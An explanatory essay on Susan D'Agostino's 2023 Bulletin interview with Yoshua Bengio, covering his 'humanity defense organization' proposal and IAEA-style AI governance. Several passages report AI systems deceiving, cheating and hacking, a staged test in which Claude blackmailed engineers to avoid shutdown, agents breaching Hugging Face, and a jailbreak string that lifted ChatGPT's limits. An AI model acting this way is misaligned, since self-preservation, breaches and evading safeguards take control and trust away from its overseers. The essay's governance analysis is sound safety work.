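# Susan D'Agostino's reporting on AI governance for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

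## D'Agostino's work and her articles on AI

Susan D'Agostino is an American mathematician and science writer. She was an editor and later a contributor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publication on nuclear weapons and other dangers from science and technology. Her reporting on AI governance there centers on an October 2023 interview with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio called for a "humanity defense organization", a body that would prepare defenses against dangerous AI in case regulation fails. At the time, others were proposing an international AI agency modeled on the one that inspects civilian nuclear programs, and governments and AI companies were writing their first rules for the most capable models. The main question her reporting raises is how Bengio's idea differs from those proposals and rules.

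### The Bulletin and its interest in AI

Scientists at the University of Chicago who had helped build the atomic bomb, and had protested against using it on people, started the Bulletin in 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the University of Chicago (2021), they wanted fellow scientists to help shape national and international policy on nuclear technology, so the Bulletin was concerned with governance from the start. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, introduced in 1947, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), its Science and Security Board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The board named "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among dangers that call for international cooperation, along with nuclear war, climate change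 and the misuse of biotechnology.

Covering AI fits the Bulletin's founding concerns. Eugene Rabinowitch, a co-founder who had worked on the bomb, worried about a "Pandora's box of modern science" and saw nuclear physics as only the first thing to come out of it. Rachel Bronson, who became the Bulletin's executive director in 2015, explained his concern in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*, recorded in 2016. In early 2024 Bronson told a Chicago audience that the Bulletin had been early to call climate change an existential risk because it thought about the political and ethical implications of science. By then, the student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported, the Bulletin's remit included any existential threat that could arise from scientific and technological advances. It still regarded nuclear weapons and climate change as the two main threats.

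AI is now an established part of that remit. In December 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) divided its main coverage into nuclear matters, climate, biological threats and other disruptive technologies, and it specifically named AI in the last group. Goudarzi (2025), in *Introduction*, opened the section on disruptive technologies by pointing out that inventions since the printing press have often improved life while carrying a risk of much worse effects.

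The editors also already had a concept for the problem: dual use, which means that a technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Enriched uranium fuels power stations and, at higher enrichment, can be used in bombs. An anniversary essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes the magazine's attention since the war to "both sides of the nuclear dual-use problem". AI is also dual-use because a model that helps a chemist look for a drug may help someone else look for a poison. How much further the comparison goes is disputed. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero judged the differences between the two technologies significant.

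### From mathematics to nuclear risk

D'Agostino was a mathematician before she became a journalist. She dropped calculus in high school, studied anthropology in college, enrolled in a precalculus night class at 25 and eventually earned a mathematics doctorate at Dartmouth College. After nearly a decade as a mathematics professor, she gave up a tenured post to write. She told this story to the mathematician Allison Henrich in August 2021, in their *An Interview with Science Writer Susan D'Agostino*. She said she had wanted to write since her teens and had pursued mathematics partly to have something to write about.

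The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists hired D'Agostino in February 2021. In the magazine's *Susan D'Agostino joins the Bulletin* (2021), editor in chief John Mecklin praised her experience in "communicating with top-level experts in many scientific fields". As associate editor, she was responsible for nuclear risk, according to the magazine's announcement of her master's degree from Johns Hopkins University, *Bulletin's Susan D'Agostino earns MA in science writing* (2021). Her other articles there include pieces on nuclear energy, nuclear weapons and climate change, so AI was at most a side interest in that job.

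Her description of the job helps explain the later interview with Bengio. In her conversation with Henrich, she said that every few weeks she went deep into a new topic, reading peer-reviewed papers and talking with researchers, some as sources for her stories and others as authors she edited. She called turning their papers into readable prose "a daily challenge". One of the things she liked most was talking "one-on-one with the world's top scientists", and she saw herself as an intermediary between them and curious readers without their training. She also thought journalists did a poor job of choosing whom to quote, and wanted more women and underrepresented scientists as sources and authors.

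She later became a technology reporter at Inside Higher Ed, a news outlet that covers American colleges and universities, where she regularly wrote about AI. According to Spencer Fellows, her topics included how to design assignments once students have ChatGPT, how AI is changing college writing, and what computing pioneers see as their field's challenges. She then won a Spencer fellowship, which supports journalists who cover education, to study the rapid spread of AI in American university life and its risks and benefits for students and society.

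Alongside these jobs, she wrote question-and-answer interviews for Quanta, a magazine about mathematics and science. Quanta's author page, *Susan D'Agostino*, lists interviews with the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the programmer Donald Knuth in early 2020, and with Vinton Cerf, who helped create the internet, in October 2020. Her interview with Alexei Efros, who studies how machines see differently from humans, appeared on October 24, 2023, within days of the Bengio interview. Her interview with Raj Reddy, an AI pioneer who still expected the technology to improve lives, followed in December 2024. By the time she interviewed Bengio, she had several years' practice at getting prominent computer scientists to explain their work to outsiders.

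### The setting in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They cited "profound risks to society and humanity". Their request covered what is known as frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A rule tied to a particular model, as the letter's request was, quickly becomes outdated as more capable models are released.

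On May 30 a second group published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hinton and Bengio are among the researchers whom journalists call the "godfathers" of AI.

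Both documents were partly motivated by fear of a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. This worry is separate from dual use. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing emails is misusing a tool that works as designed, and ordinary policing may help. Loss of control can happen without anyone misusing the system. Bengio later described the danger as machines much smarter than people that "have their own preservation goals", as quoted in OODA Loop's *A Godfather of AI Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*. Such machines would have a reason to resist being switched off.

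Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin on the day of the May statement, was unimpressed by it. Goudarzi argued that AI is not a tsunami and that its makers can slow its development if they are frightened of it. The article quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract the public from data theft, energy use, bias and a polluted information supply. Goudarzi added that language models make many errors because they predict text from patterns without understanding it.

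That last argument was about the models of early 2023 and is much weaker now. The companies did not pause, and OODA Loop reports that they spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models that carry out long chains of reasoning and increasingly act on their own for users. Bender's complaint does not depend on the models being weak, because a company could build a dangerous system and still find talk of extinction a convenient distraction from what its products do today. The warnings also grew stronger. Bengio and Hinton later joined more than 2,000 people in seeking a ban on developing "superintelligence", according to The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

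### The articles under her byline

D'Agostino has one confirmed Bulletin article on governing advanced AI, "'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio: We need a humanity defense organization", a question-and-answer interview from October 2023 that WIRED also published. The Bulletin's October 19, 2023 newsletter names her as the interviewer and calls her a "science writer", without mentioning a staff post. The article's summary lists its topics as attention-grabbing headlines about AI, taboos among AI researchers, and the reasons top researchers may disagree about the risks. The interview also covers governance through Bengio's fear that AI could develop faster than anyone can regulate it, which The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* identified as central.

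Another possible AI article is an interview by D'Agostino that appears under the tag "brain" at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Bulletin files it under artificial intelligence, climate change, disruptive technologies, nuclear risk and nuclear weapons, which suggests that the conversation covered several global threats, including AI. It is probably separate from the Bengio interview, which matches another Bulletin entry, filed only under AI and disruptive technologies, much better. Its title, date and interviewee remain unidentified, so it cannot safely be used as evidence of any view on AI governance. D'Agostino may have written other AI pieces for the Bulletin.

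D'Agostino wrote a small share of the Bulletin's AI coverage, which took up "a generous amount of real estate" in 2023 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). One Bulletin listing shows one of her AI interviews next to an article by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of claims made for AI. Klyman and Piliero wrote the comparison of AI with the atomic bomb, and her name is on none of the identified Bulletin articles about the October 2023 US executive order on AI.

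### One expert at a time

D'Agostino favors edited interviews with one accomplished researcher, with few or no opposing voices. A news story about Bengio's proposal for a humanity defense organization might have quoted him twice and a critic once. The interview gives him room to explain how he gets from a claim about the technology to a claim about institutions. He needs that room because the proposal sounds extravagant as a headline and is only as convincing as the reasons for it. D'Agostino has a doctorate in mathematics, so she is also well placed to notice when a step in the argument is missing.

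The drawback of a one-on-one interview is that nobody else is there to object. This matters most when Bengio explains why leading researchers disagree about AI risk, since he is a party to that disagreement. Readers learn how he explains his opponents' position, but not whether they would accept his explanation. In 2023, readers who wanted Bender's side had to go to Goudarzi's article. D'Agostino's work as a whole does offer something like a debate, with Bengio's alarm in the Bulletin and Reddy's optimism in Quanta fourteen months later, but neither man was there to answer the other.

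Bengio's scientific authority concerns how machines learn, though he also had some experience with policy, having appeared before a US Senate subcommittee that July at a hearing on principles for regulating AI. But a new international body needs governments to fund it and companies to tolerate it, and a computer scientist cannot speak for them. Readers can learn from an interview like this one what Bengio wants the organization to do and why he thinks it necessary, but they would need to consult diplomats and people who have run inspections about whether states would agree to it.

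Readers can also learn little about D'Agostino's own views from the interview format. The claims in the interview are Bengio's, including the "we need" in the headline, and D'Agostino does not endorse his answers by asking the questions. She has written opinion for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but the piece identified there is about the Doomsday Clock and nuclear risk.

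## The 2023 interview with Yoshua Bengio

Bengio helped build the technology he warned D'Agostino about. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded the Quebec AI institute Mila, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, according to Journal of Democracy's *Yoshua Bengio*. All three did foundational work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* calls him the most cited scientist alive. He was the only one of the three who had never taken a job with a tech giant (Fortune, 2023), so he was harder to dismiss as a company man.

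Other prominent researchers shared his worry. In the month of the interview, Bengio and Hinton published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and others. The interview covers much of the same ground as essays Bengio had posted on his website that summer, which give more of his reasoning.

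### How Bengio changed his mind

For most of a career that began in 1986, Bengio gave no thought to dual use, because the systems in his laboratory were so much less capable than people. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recounts reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, on the danger of losing control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument but carried on with his work.

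When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. He had spent over two years on a method for giving neural networks the deliberate reasoning they still lacked, and if it succeeded, the remaining gap might close quickly. TIME reported that his first reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", while he described a more gradual change. In both accounts, the adjustment lasted through the winter and into the spring.

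Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. By August 2023 he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interview, he gave a looser estimate of a few years or decades, and worried that a few years would not be enough time to deal with the threats to democracy and national security.

These figures are fairly rough judgments. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, Bengio gave the same 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, this time with 95% confidence. He treated human-level and superhuman AI as nearly the same milestone because of an argument he took from Hinton. People share about 39 bits of information per second through speech, whereas computers can pass on what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, so a machine that learned as well as a person would soon know much more than any person. Bengio's reason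 for revising his estimate is more informative than the exact range. He was a specialist in the missing ability, and he had seen it begin to appear without any obvious new idea behind it.

### The dangers he described

Bengio is concerned about dual use because people can easily redirect a language model, either with a written instruction or by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of chosen examples. Neither method takes much skill. Because of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that set a chatbot to pursue goals on the internet, he became convinced that turning a conversational system into an agent, a system that acts on its own, was just as easy.

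Bengio told the US Senate in a written statement that people might lose control of a powerful AI if someone deliberately instructed it to put its own preservation first. He noted that some AI researchers have publicly said they would like machines to replace humanity. Developers may also fail to give a system the goals they intended, since nobody knows how to do so reliably. His example was a sequence of characters that, typed before a request, got ChatGPT to answer questions without its usual limits. The example shows that the safeguards were weak, which supports his fear of misuse better than his fear of machines with their own aims.

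The interview also covered the military dangers of AI. Bengio had long wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but his FAQ describes a less obvious problem. A military user might give a system the goal of victory, and avoiding harm to people would then come second, which could lead to a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

He also feared that AI would give a few companies economic dominance and potentially political control, as The Decoder reported from the interview. This fear is in tension with his fear of misuse, because the simplest way to keep dangerous models from criminals is to let only a few trusted organizations hold them. Bengio acknowledged such trade-offs in the FAQ. He would restrict access only when a system was superhuman and nobody had shown it to be safe, and he didn't want any single company or country to hold such systems.

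Bengio's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is about access. According to the FAQ, the danger of a technology depends on its power, its autonomy and how many people can use it. A nuclear bomb is extremely powerful, but the material is hard to get and very few people can operate the weapons, whereas anyone can download software that its makers have put online. He also compared AI with climate change. Nobody would treat the droughts that climate change already causes as a reason to ignore future sea-level rise, and he likewise didn't see discrimination by present AI systems as a reason to ignore future AI.

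### Whether regulation prevents a catastrophe or delays it

Bengio told D'Agostino that regulation can "reduce the probabilities of catastrophes or, equivalently, push back the time" when one happens. He added that it might also make the catastrophe smaller. Reducing the probability of a catastrophe and delaying it are mathematically equivalent only under a particular assumption.

As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a catastrophe is 2% in every year that none has yet occurred, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the ten-year risk is about 18%. In general, a yearly risk *p* gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* years. If regulation halves the yearly risk to 1%, the ten-year risk falls to about 10%, and it takes about twenty years to reach 18%. Halving the yearly risk is therefore equivalent to roughly doubling the time it takes to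 reach the same total risk.

This works because the yearly risk is constant. Bengio expects the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable. If the risk were instead 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and so on, up to 10% in the tenth, the ten-year total would be about 43%. Halving the risk in every year would bring the total down to about 24%, which is still a large benefit. But if the halved risk kept rising by half a percentage point a year, the total would pass 43% in the fifteenth year. The regulation would then gain less than five years, compared with ten in the first example.

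The benefit of regulation also depends on what it slows down and whether the danger ever ends. Making systems of a given capability safer lowers the risk whenever they arrive, whereas a rule that only slows capability delays the danger without reducing it, unless people use the time to learn how to control the systems. If researchers solve the control problem after ten years, the drop from 18% to 10% is permanent. If they never solve it, even a small constant yearly risk adds up to near certainty, and regulation only delays the harm.

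Bengio's own formula, in the FAQ, does without yearly rates. It asks experts for four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- *B*: given *A*, someone instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone makes one that is autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people did not intend.
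- *D*: existing defenses prevent a catastrophe anyway.

The risk is then *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). With invented values of 50%, 50%, 20% and 80% for *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, the risk is 6%. Improving the defenses from 80% to 90% halves it to 3%, which is a simple argument for working on defenses as well as rules. The formula treats *B* and *C* as independent, though carelessness about one would probably accompany carelessness about the other.

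Bengio added that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. That is true only if misuse is already unlikely. Again using invented figures, if one user in a million would attempt something catastrophic and ten million people have access, an attempt is almost certain. With ten thousand users the chance is about 1%, so the thousandfold restriction cuts the risk only about a hundredfold.

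### Why researchers avoided the subject, and why they disagree

Bengio begins his explanation of the taboo with his own experience. Before 2023, he had never considered that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should stay private. He was glad that other people studied AI safety and left them to it. In the August essay, he argues that researchers want to see their work as good, so they push away the thought that it could be destructive or find comfort in reassuring arguments. Press coverage did not make it easier to speak openly. According to a BBC headline in May 2023, he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he insists he never said that. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on being useful to society.

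Bengio explains disagreement among leading researchers partly by psychology and partly by a lack of evidence. Nobody has experience with machines more intelligent than people, so there are no statistics on what is safe. Machine-learning models that fit the same data can still make very different predictions about cases unlike anything in it, and he thinks experts are in a similar position. He also cites a disagreement from 1939, when Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard when there are decisions to make.

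The psychological account does not show whether AI is dangerous, because a researcher who wants AI to be safe may still be right that it is. Bengio accepts that biases probably affect his own thinking too.

Of Bengio's opponents, LeCun, who was working at Meta in 2023, is closest to him in standing. According to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, the two differ over how soon the danger might come and whether industry can contain it. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that LeCun does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks to humanity. If LeCun is right about both timing and industry, restrictions now would provide little protection despite their large drawbacks.

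Skeptics had told Bengio that nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, so it made sense to wait until people understood what very powerful AI looks like. This is the best argument for waiting, and Bengio used to believe it, but in the FAQ he replied that a technology with over 100 million users was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He also pointed out that licensing, audits and reporting requirements do not depend on the exact design of a machine, just as rules on biological agents need not name every pathogen.

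Bengio replies to LeCun that they both accept that a catastrophe is possible, so precaution should guide policy. But precautions have drawbacks, and how much precaution is justified depends on how likely the danger is, which the two men dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's view that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable, but that leaves open what level he would accept. His point about the slowness of governments is more persuasive, because if treaties take ten years and the machines might arrive in five, waiting for certainty means acting too late.

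In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written about a year after the FAQ, Bengio mentions many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun". He told Maclean's that the hardest part for him psychologically was having unproductive debates with colleagues who are his friends, because they would not consider what he saw as cautious reasoning and they saw as speculation.

Other critics object more to Bengio's priorities than to his forecasts. In Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the journalist Alex Reisner complains that Bengio discussed future deception by AI without mentioning how fake videos already affect public debate. Bengio worked for years on discrimination and other social effects of AI, so it is hard to accuse him of indifference. In his FAQ, he also argues that audits, testing and oversight would help with both present and future harms. That is a fair answer about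 regulation, but it is less convincing about public attention, which is limited.

### His position in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Bengio based his arguments mostly on what AI systems might do in the future. By June 2025 he was citing behaviors already seen in leading models, including deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation (Fortune, 2025). Some of this evidence came from staged tests. In one that Goldman describes, the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude model would, in some scenarios, try to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

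The evidence from 2026 is stronger because it includes a real break-in. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces such incidents to how companies train their models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, and then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at pursuing goals may seek both without being asked. Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses. If they are right, misbehavior could become more severe as models become more capable, which is the rising-risk case in which delay gains less time.

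He has since put that expectation more bluntly. ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that he considers it "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through human defenses if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves misalignment.

Yet he has also become more hopeful about a technical solution. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, had convinced him that people can build AI without hidden goals. He recalled feeling "desperate" three years earlier. But in the June 2023 FAQ he was already "quite confident" that a superhuman system could safely answer questions if it had no goals of its own. He also recognized a weakness in this approach, that someone could write a program around such a system that acts on its answers, much as AutoGPT did with ChatGPT.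 He still thinks a technical solution is not enough without governance.

By September 2026, Bengio was co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), and was addressing members of the Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the global threats, all of which he had already written about in 2023. He asked for frontier AI to be licensed, as with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe both before training it and before releasing it. A week earlier he had told AFP that "society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place."

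## Bengio's defense organization and the nuclear-agency model

In D'Agostino's Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interview, Bengio called for treaties like those on nuclear risk, and for a humanity defense organization in case regulation failed. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), published the month before, proposes a network of research laboratories with the same purpose, which is the closest thing to a design for that organization.

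### A network of defensive laboratories

Bengio expects regulation to fail in ordinary ways. Some countries will have weak rules or none. A company or an army racing its rivals may skimp on safety, terrorists will ignore the rules, and careless people will break them by accident. The rules themselves may be poor, because nobody yet knows the best way to test for catastrophic risks. He wants a "Plan B" in case any of these failures releases what he calls a rogue AI, a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person intended them.

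The plan is to build AI systems that can defend people against rogue ones. Bengio imagines attacks by large numbers of chatbots that study individual voters and persuade them, or by millions of computer viruses acting together in a way no human team could devise. Existing cybersecurity assumes human attackers. Bengio reasons that people facing an opponent smarter than themselves will need help that is smarter too. The labs would therefore work on defensive systems and on ways to control them, and would probably make AI more capable in the process.

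Each lab would be an independent nonprofit funded mostly by governments. Its rules would forbid it to use AI for military or economic dominance. Bengio doesn't want companies to run the labs, because investors expect revenue, and an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. He doesn't want governments to run them either, since they might use the work against other countries or their own political opponents. A group of democracies would negotiate the funding so that they could rule out such aims. An umbrella organization would coordinate the labs, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computers and some of their money. Ties to the United Nations or a similar body would help keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries.

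The labs would keep their defensive methods secret, along with any discovery that made AI more capable. A rogue AI could read any defense published on the internet and look for ways around it. Bengio also assumes that people will build rogue AIs from the latest published research, so labs with better, unpublished methods should have stronger systems. The labs would still share useful by-products, for instance in medicine, with universities and companies, and would probably share some safety methods with countries outside the network.

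Bengio wants several labs mainly to avoid a "single point of failure," as he puts it in a short summary on his website, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*. If a member country stopped being a democracy, or one lab lost control of a system, the others would have AI of similar strength to counter it. The labs would also try different approaches and compete to some extent, as academic research groups do. Many governments would have to cooperate anyway to put the defenses in place, because computer viruses cross borders.

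### What a nuclear-style agency does

Others proposed an international AI agency with a different purpose in 2023. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, predicted a need for "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. An international authority would oversee only AI projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect them, require audits and restrict deployment.

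Altman also cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate that month, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favored the idea but that only member states could create such an agency, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Speaking to the Security Council in July, he listed the IAEA and the international bodies for civil aviation and climate science as possible models, according to a United Nations transcript. The think tank CIRSD counts Gary Marcus and the AI ethics expert Rumman Chowdhury among the supporters and describes several of the opponents as experts in the nuclear field.

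Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to use nuclear material to make them, and the IAEA's inspections check whether they comply. IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains that each state declares what material it has, how much, where it is and what it is for. Inspectors then verify the declaration. As of 2017, about 245 inspectors made roughly 2,000 trips a year to cover more than 1,100 facilities. Because a state can leave material out of its declaration, the agency can credibly rule out hidden material only in countries that have accepted an additional agreement giving it more information and access.

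The IAEA statute requires inspectors to report any breach to the director general, who passes the report to the board of governors. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency can stop its own assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend a member's privileges. The Security Council or individual governments decide on any harsher measures.

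Iran shows how slow and uncertain that last stage can be. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The board did not refer the breach to the Security Council until September 2026, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to 3, but Russia and China, which can veto any Council action, voted against it. In the meantime Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. Inspections had allowed the IAEA to estimate Iran's stockpile precisely, but they could not make Iran comply. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and it is unclear how much survived.

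### Where the comparison breaks down

In an AI version of the IAEA, countries or companies would declare their advanced chips, the data centers that house them and their largest training runs. Inspectors would visit the data centers, check what the chips had been doing and test the finished models. Breaches would go to a board and then, presumably, to the Security Council. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes proposals for an agency that would monitor chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium.

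Chips are the closest parallel in AI to nuclear material. In their Bulletin article *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power. But chips are easier to replace than enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China and to better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same hardware. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore become less effective over time.

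It is harder to inspect what people use the chips for. Klyman and Piliero note that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so an inspector who finds some has good reason to be suspicious. Inspectors have no such sign at a data center, because any capable model is dual-use. They can estimate from the number of chips how large a model someone could train, but they would have to test the model to learn what it can do. Bengio's doubts about the available tests also apply here.

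The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for the finished model, because it is a file. The IAEA's board can ask for the return of nuclear material, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's safeguards cheaply. The IAEA deals with states, whereas most notable AI models come from companies. Klyman and Piliero count 51 built by companies in 2023 and only two built by governments. Under a similar agency for AI, a state would have to answer for firms it may not fully control.

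The Bulletin had published an earlier criticism by the defense expert Ian J. Stewart on June 9, 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI's proposal. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible, and that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He wanted researchers to identify such paths before anyone designed controls, and he raised the dominance of private companies and the intangible nature of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* That month, Afina and Lewis (2023) reached the same conclusion in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a British policy institute.

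Stewart was probably right about how states behave, but his order of work is risky if the danger arrives quickly. Countries reached agreements on nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Klyman and Piliero hope that policymakers will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. They would limit conduct, which is easier to restrict than the technology. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give notice of dangerous naval maneuvers, and Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notices for AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They also recommend that rivals share safety technology, as the United States did when it gave the Soviets a design for electronic locks that restrict access to nuclear weapons. Bengio's plan to give safety methods to countries outside his network is similar.

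These criticisms are convincing against an agency that tries to stop models from spreading. They are weaker against OpenAI's narrower proposal, which covered only the few projects with enormous computing power. Klyman and Piliero themselves think controlling chips could limit who builds the most advanced models.

### Verifying restraint and building defenses

An IAEA for AI would check that countries and companies were holding back from dangerous AI projects, while Bengio's labs would build defenses in case someone did not. The labs are meant for cases inspectors can do little about, namely projects they don't know of and governments that shut them out. But the labs would not reduce the number of dangerous projects. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio asked for both the lab network and a treaty with international monitoring, and suggested that a share in AI's benefits might persuade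 countries of the Global South to sign. The IAEA makes a similar offer, since its statute commits it to spreading peaceful nuclear technology.

Bengio's network might also need outside inspection. A secret group of labs funded by democracies and working closely with their security services could look like a weapons program to China or Russia. The rule against military use would reassure them only if outsiders could verify that the labs followed it. But the labs would have good reason to hide their defenses from those outsiders, and Bengio does not explain how they could allow inspection while keeping their defenses secret.

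Wasil discusses a third design, a single international lab with a ban on comparable research anywhere else. Demis Hassabis has supported a version of it under the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The ban would require inspections almost everywhere. Bengio's network could start with a handful of willing countries, but it would not stop the AI race outside it. In favor of the ban, Wasil argues that it would have to hold only until researchers had learned to control advanced AI, so an agreement that eventually weakened could still have served its purpose.

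### Objections to the defense labs

Bengio concedes that a defense lab might create the danger it studies, because its operators could misuse a defensive system or lose control of it. He proposes more research on control and says the other labs could respond. But more labs also mean more chances of an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that each lab has a 2% chance of losing control of a system. With five independent labs, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If an accident would always end in catastrophe when there is only one lab, five labs are safer than one only if the others can contain at least about four accidents in five.

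They might not manage that. The labs would share their progress, so a flaw in a common method could affect all of them at once. Equal strength may also not be enough against a biological attack, because the defenders have to stop every attempt.

Bengio himself worries about concentrated power, and told D'Agostino that even safe AI systems could be powerful enough to threaten democracy. As safeguards, he proposes multiple nonprofit labs supervised by several countries. In a later opinion piece, *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure*, he cites OpenAI as evidence of investors' influence and calls for oversight by a national regulator, civil society, independent academics and the international community. Having so many overseers would make a lab harder for any one group to control, but could also slow its response to an attack that develops in hours.

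Companies could also outspend the labs, and Bengio's answer here is the least complete. He admits that a for-profit organization could probably raise money faster, and he proposes public funding and shared computers, but he sets no budget. He also assumes that rogue AIs will come from published research, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. If the danger can start inside a leading company, the defenders have to keep up with its unreleased models, which would take far more money.

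### What exists in 2026

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is the closest thing to one of his labs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it started with $30 million to build "non-agentic" AI, which has no goals of its own, and use it to check other companies' systems. In a talk that spring, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio called such a system a "Scientist AI" because it would try to understand the world without trying to change it. It could serve as a guardrail for AI agents, for example by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

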